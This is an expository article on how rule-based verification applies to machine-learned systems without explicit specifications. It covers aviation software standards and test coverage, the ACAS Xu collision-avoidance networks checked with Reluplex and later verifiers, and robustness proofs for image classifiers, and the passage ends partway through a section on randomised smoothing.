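# Rule-based verification of machine-learned systems that have no explicit specification

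## What verification needs, and what learned systems lack

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, the statement of what the system must and must not do. For software whose failure can kill, as in aircraft or medical devices, engineers usually build the program from written requirements, trace each part back to the requirement it serves, and verify the program against those requirements. This practice, called rule-based verification, depends on someone being able to write the requirements down. Machine learning, in which a computer derives a program's behaviour from examples, is appealing largely because it can be used for tasks whose requirements nobody has managed to write down, such as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. Engineers and regulators therefore disagree about what checking such a system could establish, and about whether it should be used where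 errors can kill.

### A small program and its specification

A requirement is something that the people who need a program want it to do, such as return the larger of two numbers, a and b. The specification makes this exact: the result must equal a or b, and it must be no smaller than either. The program itself returns a if a is greater than b, and otherwise returns b.

Computer scientists have a standard way to define correctness for such a program S, using a condition ψ (psi) that holds before it runs and a condition φ (phi) that must hold afterwards. S is correct if, whenever it starts with ψ true, it stops with φ true. Here ψ is "a and b are numbers", and φ is the two-part condition on the result. Goodloe gives this formula in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a 2022 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, and adds that anyone who can write φ can also deduce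 what counts as undesired behaviour. Goodloe calls requirements refined to this point an actionable specification, meaning one precise enough to decide, for any given input, whether the output is acceptable.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a property for every input in a stated range. A property is one precise claim about the system's behaviour. For the one-line program, the proof has two cases. If a is greater than b, the program returns a, which is one of the inputs and larger than the other. If not, b is at least as large as a, and the program returns b. The two cases cover every pair of numbers. The model treats a and b as ideal numbers, so a computer that rounds large values needs a further argument.

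A proof of this kind can succeed even if the program is useless. Suppose the program was meant to pick the more serious of two altitude errors, 300 feet below the assigned height (−300) and 50 feet above it (50). It returns 50, which meets its specification, but the crew needed −300, the error further from zero. Validation is checking that a specification captures what people need, and no proof about the program can replace it.

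### Requirements, code and tests in civil aviation

Airliner software is a full-scale example of rule-based verification. For about two decades, manufacturers mostly won approval for this software by complying with the standard DO-178B (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate '78*). Its successor, DO-178C, appeared in December 2011. A safety assessment first assigns each piece of software a design assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure would have no effect on safety. The level determines how much evidence the developer must provide.

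At level A, developers refine system requirements into high-level software requirements, then low-level requirements, and then source code. They also keep links in both directions. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), every system requirement must be linked to code and a test, and every piece of code must be linked back to a requirement. Code with no corresponding requirement counts against the applicant even if it works perfectly.

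Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, did this at level B for software that steers an uncrewed aircraft away from other traffic. They started from NASA's published functional requirements and wrote 16 high-level requirements, then 32 low-level ones. Under one low-level requirement, the traffic-detection function must read the sensor inputs whenever the sensor is active. Under the next, it must check that the detection range and viewing angles are within safe limits. With requirements this detailed, a programmer knows what to write and a reviewer can check whether it has been written.

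Zrelli and colleagues made their most useful discovery before they had any code. They translated the high-level requirements into Alloy, a formal language with a tool that searches for situations in which a stated rule fails. The tool found a case where the system had identified a collision threat but commanded no manoeuvre. They traced the failure to two numbered requirements that a person could read and correct. Number 8 did not specify when a manoeuvre should begin, and number 9 gave no order of priority when several threats appeared at once. They rewrote both, added two more detailed requirements, and ran the search again without finding a counterexample. Alloy searches only small cases, here with up to five objects of each kind, so the result is good evidence but not proof.

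Tests come from the requirements as well, and the developer then has to show that they were thorough enough. For the most critical software the yardstick is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, written for the standard's previous edition, explain it on a decision with two conditions, "A or B". Imagine an alarm that must sound if another aircraft is too close (A) or if the sensor has failed (B). MC/DC demands that the tests enter and leave the program at every possible point, that every condition and every decision take both of its values, and that each condition be shown to change the outcome on its own. Three tests do this for the alarm:

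| Test | A: aircraft too close | B: sensor failed | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | sounds |
| 2 | false | true | sounds |
| 3 | false | false | silent |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B. A weaker rule would require only that each condition and the decision take both values, and two tests would satisfy it, one with both conditions true and one with both false. Those two tests would also pass if the programmer had typed "and" where the requirement was "or".

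Trying every combination would be safer still, but a decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, and Hayhurst and colleagues cite avionics code containing decisions with more than 36 conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second. MC/DC needs as few as n + 1 tests, or 37 for 36 conditions.

Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage measures the tests and is not itself a test. Engineers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and then check which code they reached. Unreached code points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody asked for. If engineers wrote the tests from the code instead, the tests could reach all of it and still miss a requirement that no programmer had implemented.

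### Training, and what coverage measures in a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In the usual form of training, engineers choose the number of layers and a few settings, give the weights starting values, and feed in examples labelled with the right answers. An optimisation algorithm repeatedly compares the network's answers with the right ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) contrasts conventional developers, who work deductively by writing rules as code, with training, which produces the rules inductively from data. Nobody sets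 a particular weight to satisfy a particular requirement, so engineers cannot trace a weight back to a requirement the way they trace code in aviation.

The program that returns the larger of two numbers shows what this does to testing. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a network with three hidden neurons (those between input and output) that does the job exactly. It computes ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). The last two terms always come to b, and the first adds whatever a has in excess of b. Anyone can check it by hand. Bollig then sets beside it a network of the same shape with less tidy weights:

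- first neuron: ReLU(0.33a + 0.2b)
- second neuron: ReLU(−0.1a + 1.13b)
- third neuron: ReLU(1.03a − 1.03b)
- output: 0.24 × first + 0.84 × second + 0.97 × third + 0.07

It is harder to tell what this network computes. For 4 and 93 it returns 92.79, which is close. For 3 and 2 it returns 3.049, also close, and all three hidden neurons are active. For 0 and 0 it returns 0.07, and all three are inactive. The last two tests together cover both possible outcomes for every hidden neuron, and both answers are within 0.1 of the right one. Yet the network returns 107.9 for 100 and 0, and it returns 0.07 for −100 and −50, where the right answer is −50.

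Larger networks behave similarly under such measures. Code coverage is the least informative, since every input runs through the same multiplications and additions. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs executed all the code of every network but never activated more than 34% of the neurons in any of them. That gap was an argument for using neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. High neuron coverage also proved easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reports that two inputs were enough for LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Faults still turned up after neuron coverage had reached 100%.

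MC/DC transfers badly to neural networks. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) observe in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* that a network whose neurons use a smooth activation function contains no branches, so one test satisfies the criterion. They argue that with ReLU, each neuron is a branch, so the possibilities grow exponentially with the number of neurons and MC/DC becomes intractable. That conclusion is too strong on the tutorial's definition, because a ReLU neuron is a decision with a single condition and needs only its two outcomes covered, as in Bollig's network. The combinations of outcomes across neurons grow exponentially, but MC/DC does not require covering them all.

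Researchers have since designed stricter variants. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes a family of metrics that treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Tests must show that each condition independently affects the decision. These metrics may well help find faults, but they cannot supply tests whose expected results follow from requirements, and coverage under DO-178C depends on such tests. Goodloe judges that reaching neuron coverage is "not difficult, but not very meaningful either".

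### The argument against approval

These observations combine into an argument that recurs, in whole or in part, wherever people debate learned systems in dangerous settings:

1. Rule-based verification needs an actionable specification.
2. People use learned systems where nobody can write an actionable specification, and examples take its place.
3. Finitely many examples do not settle the right output for inputs that are not among them. So rule-based verification cannot show that a learned system does what people intend.
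4. Safety-critical uses require rule-based verification. So regulators cannot approve learned systems for those uses.

Goodloe accepts most of this argument but not its conclusion. Goodloe recommends building the systems for which actionable specifications exist and leaving the rest to basic research.

Premise 1 is almost true by definition, since any check compares an output with something. Goodloe gives the example of an autopilot that must stay inside a mapped boundary. A run-time monitor, a separate component that watches a system in use and triggers a fallback when a rule is broken, can check this throughout a flight, but no monitor can check whether an image classifier has correctly identified a bluebird. People can still dispute how much of the wanted behaviour the specification must cover for verification to be worthwhile.

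Goodloe's main example for premise 2 is a program that sorts pictures of birds. Its developers may have many gigabytes of labelled photographs, "but what exactly would constitute a specification of a hummingbird or a cardinal?" A field guide would not be enough, because a specification would have to determine whether every possible grid of pixels shows a hummingbird. The lack of a specification also makes testing difficult, because the only way to find the right answer for a new picture is to ask a person to look at it. Bollig makes the same point about dogs and cats, and adds that if people could write such a definition, they would probably not need the network.

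The "probably" in that last step is necessary. A specification determines whether an answer is right, but checking an answer can be far easier than finding one. For example, anyone can multiply two factors together to confirm a factorisation that took a computer months. Engineers also train networks for jobs they already know how to specify, because the network runs faster or uses less memory; Goodloe mentions aircraft fuel management and collision avoidance. Premise 2 is therefore false as a claim about every learned system. It is most persuasive for perception, the task of working out what a camera or other sensor has picked up.

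Much of the confusion about premise 2 comes from the phrase "no specification", which people apply to three different situations.

The bird classifier has no specification of any kind. People recognise a hummingbird without being able to state how, so engineers have only examples to work from. Goodloe hopes that topological data analysis, a branch of mathematics that looks for stable shapes in large data sets, could help in such cases. If the data have such a shape, a correct program should respect it, and engineers could check that it does. This research was at an early stage in 2022.

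Some learned systems do have a specification, but only in ordinary language. A company that deploys a language model, for example, can write pages of standing instructions about what the model should and should not do. Zietsman explains that aviation's method does not carry over to such a document because prose has no formal basis. Aviation code and requirements share one, so engineers can test the code objectively against the requirements. Aircraft requirements also begin as English sentences, and Goodloe reports that NASA engineers generate run-time monitors from requirements written in a restricted, structured English. But engineers can refine "begin a manoeuvre for every detected threat" until a test either passes or fails, and nobody knows how to do the same for "be helpful and avoid harm".

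In the third situation, a specification exists for part of the behaviour. Cheng and colleagues studied a network that suggests manoeuvres to a car on a motorway from 84 inputs describing the car, its neighbours and the road. Nobody can specify good driving completely, but one easily stated requirement is that the network must never suggest a large leftward speed when there is a vehicle to the left. A set of such requirements, called properties, makes up a partial specification. Every correct system must have these properties, but a bad system can have them too, such as one that never changes lane. Local robustness, the property that small changes to one given input do not alter the output label, is also a partial specification, because a label can be stable and wrong.

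*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists a "specification bottleneck" first among its challenges. It proposes having large general-purpose AI models draft candidate requirements, which consistency checks, test evidence and human reviewers would then confirm or reject. This could save time where people know the rules but have not formalised them. It is much less promising for a concept like "hummingbird", because the reviewers would have no definition of their own to compare the draft with.

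Premise 3 is a point of logic, and the two-number program illustrates it. Suppose the only examples are that 3 and 2 return 3, 4 and 9 return 9, and 4 and 93 return 93. These examples fit both "return the larger number" and "return the number furthest from zero". For −5 and −3, the first rule returns −3 and the second returns −5, and the examples don't show which is correct. More examples with positive numbers would not help, because the two rules always agree on them.

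Cheng and colleagues trained several networks of different sizes on the same data, after confirming that the data contained no risky leftward moves of the kind the requirement forbids. They then translated each network into mathematical constraints and computed the greatest leftward speed it could suggest with a vehicle on that side. The result was 0.47 metres per second for a network with four layers of 20 neurons, and 2.11 for one with four layers of 25. They were surprised that some of the networks satisfied the safety property and others did not. The shared training data had not determined whether a network would satisfy the property, and finding out required the property to be written down.

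Conventional testing is finite as well. Nobody runs airliner software on every possible input, and Hayhurst and colleagues warn that conclusions about software quality drawn from anything less are "fraught with danger". But conventional software, unlike a trained network, has requirements that fix the expected output for untested inputs, and source code that a reviewer can read to reason from the tested cases to the untested ones.

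A better reply is statistical. Developers test the finished network on examples held back from training and measure its error rate. If the inputs in service come from the same source as those examples, this rate is a fair estimate of how often the network will go wrong. Goodloe concedes an argument of this sort, "at best". It does not refute premise 3, because an error rate cannot establish the right output for a particular case. It also fails when conditions change. But it is evidence, and someone deciding whether to permit a system might reasonably find a low error rate more useful than a proof about a minor property. Whether they may rely on it depends on premise 4.

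Premise 4 is a claim about institutions, and it is the easiest premise to contest. Tambon and colleagues quote a common definition of certification that seems to support it, in which a third party gives written assurance that a product conforms to specified requirements. Without requirements, the product would have nothing to conform to. Aviation's rules are looser. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178C in a circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which calls the standard's method "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the regulations. Applicants need not use the circular, but those who choose its method must follow it in all applicable respects. The European regulator's equivalent, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*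 (2017), also lets applicants propose another method, but they must show an equivalent level of software safety and get the agency's approval for each product.

The law therefore allows alternatives to rule-based verification, provided they are as good. One candidate is the Overarching Properties, a scheme that Tambon and colleagues credit to the FAA. It replaces the long list of objectives in DO-178C with three properties. The defined behaviour must be correct and complete with respect to what people want; the system must be correct with respect to that definition in foreseeable conditions; and anything in the system that the definition does not call for must have no unacceptable effect on safety. The developer no longer has to use particular techniques such as MC/DC, but premise 1 still applies, because all three properties refer to a defined intended behaviour, which the bird classifier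 lacks. Tambon and colleagues found in 2021 that the scheme had not been widely adopted, partly because it lacked a clear checklist, and that no method for certifying learned software yet existed. Aviation regulators have since begun to adapt DO-178C practice to learned systems.

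## An aircraft collision-avoidance network with known rules

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its main job is to decide whether and how the aircraft should turn when another one comes near, and researchers have trained neural networks to do this. These networks are a well-known exception to premise 2, because people could write down much of what the networks should do.

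### From a cost model to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft already carry TCAS, a system engineers developed in response to mid-air collisions. ACAS X is its successor, and ACAS Xu is the variant for uncrewed aircraft. The designers had a computer derive the turning rules instead of writing them by hand. They modelled an encounter as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the next situation with some probability and the decision-maker sees the situation only through imperfect sensors. They penalised both collisions and unnecessary alerts, and the computer worked out which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The result is a large table of scores, in which the lowest score marks the best action.

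The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained networks that approximate it in less than 3 megabytes. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks performed as well as the original table in simulation.

The table has seven inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
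- θ, the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second
- τ, the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, in seconds
- the previous advice

The system can give five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one by 3 degrees. The engineers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and τ (nine values). Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has 300 ReLU neurons across six hidden layers, and returns five scores.

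Engineers had tested earlier collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered this insufficient for the networks, because a network accepts a continuous range of inputs and could fail at points between those tested. They wrote a program, also called Reluplex, to check whole ranges of inputs at once.

### Ten properties

Every input to these networks is a quantity that engineers already use to describe an encounter, so a condition like "the intruder is straight ahead and coming towards us" can be written directly as limits on angles and speeds. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties of this kind.

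The third property, φ3, is that the network must not answer "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching. With s for the score of an action and COC for clear of conflict, it reads:

If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then s(COC) > min(s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)).

The angles are in radians, so the intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost exactly the opposite way.

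The eighth, φ8, concerns an intruder that is behind the aircraft, flying in nearly the same direction and well separated in height. If the previous advice was weak left, the network must either repeat it or give the all-clear:

If 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, and both speeds are between 600 and 1200, then min(s(COC), s(weak left)) ≤ min(s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)).

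The table gives all ten results. The hours are totals over the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| | Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score of COC is at most 1,500 | 45 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| φ2 | Same situation: COC never has the worst score | 36 | proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 |
| φ3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never COC | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
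| φ4 | Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: never COC | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
| φ5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| φ6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: COC | 1 | proved | 50 |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: COC or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 |
| φ9 | Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
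| φ10 | Intruder far away: COC | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

The two violations had different explanations. For φ8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. For φ2, they decided that the networks were behaving acceptably and that the property was too strict, which made this a problem of validation. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advice, so if that advice was a turn, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

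### How a solver checks a ReLU network

To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If the search rules out every possible violation, the property holds.

The search relies on each ReLU neuron having only two cases, both linear. If the neuron is active, its incoming sum is at least zero and its output equals that sum. If it is inactive, the sum is at most zero and the output is zero. The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, which is also linear. Once the case of every neuron is fixed, the question becomes a list of linear equations and inequalities, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can determine whether they have a solution.

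A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the input x is an intruder's sideways position in miles, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The hidden neurons compute u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x), and the output is y = u + v, which equals the intruder's sideways distance on either side. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.

1. Look for a violation, which is an x between −1 and 1 that makes y greater than 1.
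2. Work out rough bounds. Both u and v lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This does not rule out a violation, so the solver has to split into cases.
3. Suppose the first neuron is active. Then x is at least 0 and u = x. Now −x is at most 0, so v must be 0 and the second neuron needs no split of its own. The output is y = x, which cannot exceed 1, so this case contains no violation.
4. Suppose the first neuron is inactive. Then x is at most 0 and u = 0, which forces v = −x. The output is y = −x, which cannot exceed 1 either.

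No cases remain, so the property holds. Two neurons have four possible combinations of active and inactive states, but the solver examined only two because fixing the first neuron's state determined the second's. Skipping combinations in this way is called pruning. If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.5, step 3 would have produced a counterexample such as x = 0.75, which anyone could confirm by running the network.

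A full-size network has 300 neurons and therefore 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number, so pruning is essential. Katz and colleagues tested existing general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. The best solver solved three and timed out whenever a problem required splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

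Reluplex's main advantage is that it delays splitting. It treats a neuron's incoming sum and its output as separate variables and allows them to mismatch temporarily. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a two-neuron network like the one above, asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at zero. The network's output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which requires the first neuron's output, u, to be 0.5 as well. This no longer matches that neuron's incoming sum, which is still 0, so Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5, and x must also rise to 0.5. The second neuron's sum becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0. All the values are now consistent, and Reluplex has found the answer x = 0.5 without splitting.

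Reluplex splits on a neuron only after five attempts to repair it. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons fixed all the others. For property φ3, Reluplex needed about 1,240 splits per network on average.

### Why the worst case is hard

No such shortcut is likely to work on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets a given set of linear conditions is NP-complete. This means a proposed input can be checked quickly by running the network, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose answers can be checked quickly.

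They proved it by turning a notoriously hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with the three entries p, q and r, a single ReLU neuron is enough to compute

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r).

If all three entries are 0, the result is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1. To handle "not C", the network first computes 1 − C. A final neuron adds the results for all n clauses, so the total is n only if every clause is true. The property "the output never reaches n" is therefore violated exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A network's inputs can also be fractions, so the full proof adds neurons that rule out values far from 0 and 1.

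A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that. But this result concerns the worst case. The ACAS Xu networks were not built to encode 3-SAT problems, and most of them turned out to be practical to check.

### From one answer to a whole encounter

The properties cover much less than their wording suggests. In φ3, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. Verifying the property is a sensible consistency check, but does not show that the system would have started turning early enough.

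To establish that, researchers have to check the closed loop, in which the advice turns the aircraft, the turn changes the next input, and that input changes the advice. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) worked backwards from dangerous positions to the situations that could lead to them, and found that the system was unsafe. In one encounter that goes wrong, the intruder is almost directly behind and flying in nearly the same direction. Over 11 seconds the distance shrinks from 4,208 to 1,787 feet. The advice remains a weak right turn until the intruder is about 2,300 feet away, then becomes a strong one. At 1,787 feet, five seconds are left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the distance is shrinking by about 270 feet a second. At that rate, roughly 400 feet would remain.

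Four of the 45 networks supplied advice during those 11 seconds, as τ decreased and the previous advice changed. A proof about only one of them could not have covered the encounter. The result is consistent with the good performance in simulation, because simulations sample encounters and can miss rare bad ones. A backward search can find these because it starts from the bad outcomes.

Proofs that collisions cannot happen are harder to obtain. Katz and colleagues mention an earlier project that analysed an ACAS X controller in table form to find input regions where collisions are impossible. They hoped to combine that work with their own to show that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

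### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

The results listed as "proved" in the table are also subject to rounding error. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and reset the calculation if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

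The network also runs on a computer that rounds the results of its arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign divides x by |x| + 1, and in exact arithmetic its result never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. A proof that SoftSign never decreases in exact arithmetic therefore does not hold for the program. ReLU networks have a related problem, because rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order in which the computer adds the terms.

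One remedy is to verify the code that will actually run. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters (weights and other trained numbers). On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. Even the smaller networks are difficult for these tools, which are routinely used on other kinds of software.

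### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Tools that work with idealised networks have improved much faster. Marabou succeeded Reluplex, and since 2020 an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers on shared problems. These include 186 checks of the ACAS Xu properties, with φ1 to φ4 checked on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per check. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The 186 checks include those on which Reluplex had timed out. Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved φ1, whereas the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, now settles many of the 186 checks in about two seconds. Like most of the leading tools, it combines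 case splitting with bound propagation, which computes limits on each layer's outputs and which the next section explains.

Results on other kinds of network are more mixed. The following table gives the share of checks that α,β-CROWN settled by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Checks | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
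| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Generator of road images, with a network that judges them | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The vision transformers, whose design is more complicated than plain ReLU layers, are about a thousand times smaller than the largest image generator but much harder to check. Difficulty also depends on the range of inputs. Some of the checks on VGG-16 allow only one pixel to change, so a perfect score on VGG-16 does not mean that tools can prove every property of a network that size. The sentence classifier is a small network that receives its 30 numbers from a separate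 language model, which the proof does not cover.

Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample; α,β-CROWN received one. The tool ACT reported that the property held in all 200 vision-transformer checks, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. No other tool found a counterexample, but a false proof would be hard to catch because the people who set the problems had already removed most images with known violations. ACT also received ten penalties on other problems. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second overall with no penalties.

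The organisers test for such bugs partly with 3-SAT puzzles, because the right answers are known in advance. They encode the puzzles as networks in much the same way as the NP-completeness proof does. In 2026 they also tightened the rules for counterexamples. An input now has to lie exactly within the stated range, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of the network software to check that it violates the property. Borderline cases can still depend on rounding. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds, so that a separate checker can confirm the result without anyone having to trust the verifier.

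### The table as a specification

ACAS Xu is thus a counterexample to premise 2. Goodloe notes that engineers can derive rules for it from their experience with conventional collision-avoidance systems and use those rules in tests or run-time monitors.

The ten properties are only a partial specification, since a network could satisfy them all and still give bad advice in situations they don't cover. The table is much more complete. It gives the best action for every situation it lists, and engineers can compare the network's answer with it. They would need another rule for situations that fall between the entries. Agreement with the table would show only that the network copies it faithfully. Engineers would still need to validate whether the penalties used to compute the table strike the right balance between collisions and needless turns.

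A specification this complete also makes the network easier to replace. The network's advantage was that it saved memory, and engineers can do that in other ways. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) shrinks the table by storing its decisions as a compact diagram of yes-or-no questions. Unlike a network, the diagram reproduces the table exactly, and its structure makes safety properties easier to check.

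The ACAS Xu case is therefore weak evidence about systems that people train because they have no other solution. ACAS Xu receives distances, angles and speeds calculated by other equipment, and none of the ten properties covers errors in those measurements. A network that worked from camera images would face the same problem as the bird classifier. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a University of Pennsylvania workshop report, identifies this as a general weakness of formal verification, which often cannot deal with properties that depend on an input's meaning because these typically have no mathematical form.

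## Image classifiers and a dosing network: proofs of single properties

An image classifier has no rules like those engineers wrote for ACAS Xu, because nobody can define a dog in terms of pixels. Bollig points out that some properties of a classifier are still easy to formalise. Most research on verifying classifiers has concentrated on one of these, local robustness.

### Local robustness

The property is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives a different answer. Attackers find them with much the same calculation that training uses. They work out how each pixel affects the scores and shift each one slightly in the direction that favours a wrong label.

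Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, define robustness to such changes as follows. Let F(x)[i] be the score that the network gives to label i for image x, and suppose that i has the highest score. Then x is ε-robust if

F(x′)[i] − F(x′)[j] > 0 for every other label j and every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, all pixels may change at once, each becoming lighter or darker by up to 5% of the full range, and label i must keep the highest score in every resulting image.

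A verifier can check this without a definition of a dog, because the only standard of correctness is the label a person gave to x. Geng and colleagues call this approach "data as specification".

### Bound propagation

Exact solvers like those that checked ACAS Xu can settle the question by splitting it into cases, but large image networks have too many cases to check. Bound propagation is faster. It starts with the range of allowed inputs and computes, layer by layer, the range of each neuron's possible outputs.

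Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers, which computes ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), is small enough to do by hand. Suppose it serves as a classifier that answers "high" if the output is above 2.5 and "low" otherwise. For a = 3 and b = 2 the output is 3, so the label is "high". To prove that the label survives any change of up to 0.1 in each input:

1. Write down the input ranges. a lies between 2.9 and 3.1, and b between 1.9 and 2.1.
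2. Bound the first neuron. Its sum, a − b, is at least 2.9 − 2.1 = 0.8 and at most 3.1 − 1.9 = 1.2. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone.
3. Bound the other two. The second neuron lies between 1.9 and 2.1. The third has a negative sum throughout, so it returns 0.
4. Add up. The output lies between 0.8 + 1.9 = 2.7 and 1.2 + 2.1 = 3.3, which is always above 2.5. The label is stable.

If changes of up to 0.2 are allowed, the same steps give an output between 2.4 and 3.6, and the proof fails. The label is still stable, because the larger input never drops below 2.8. The lower bound of 2.4 uses b = 2.2 in the first neuron and b = 1.8 in the second, although b can have only one value at a time. Methods like this are sound but not complete. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, a certificate (a proof of robustness for one input) guarantees that the label is stable,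 but failing to get one does not mean that the label can be changed.

Better methods pass on formulas as well as numbers. In the example, the first neuron passes on a − b and the second passes on b. These add up to a, which is at least 2.8, so the proof succeeds. When a neuron's sum could be positive or negative, no single linear formula gives its output, so the verifier encloses the ReLU between straight lines. If the sum z lies between −1 and 1, the output is at least 0 and at most (z + 1)/2. Each enclosure loosens the bounds somewhat, so leading tools split the problem into cases when the bounds become too loose.

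### Randomised smoothing

A second family of methods needs no access to the network's layers. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of their labels.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the distance within which the winning label cannot change:

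r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

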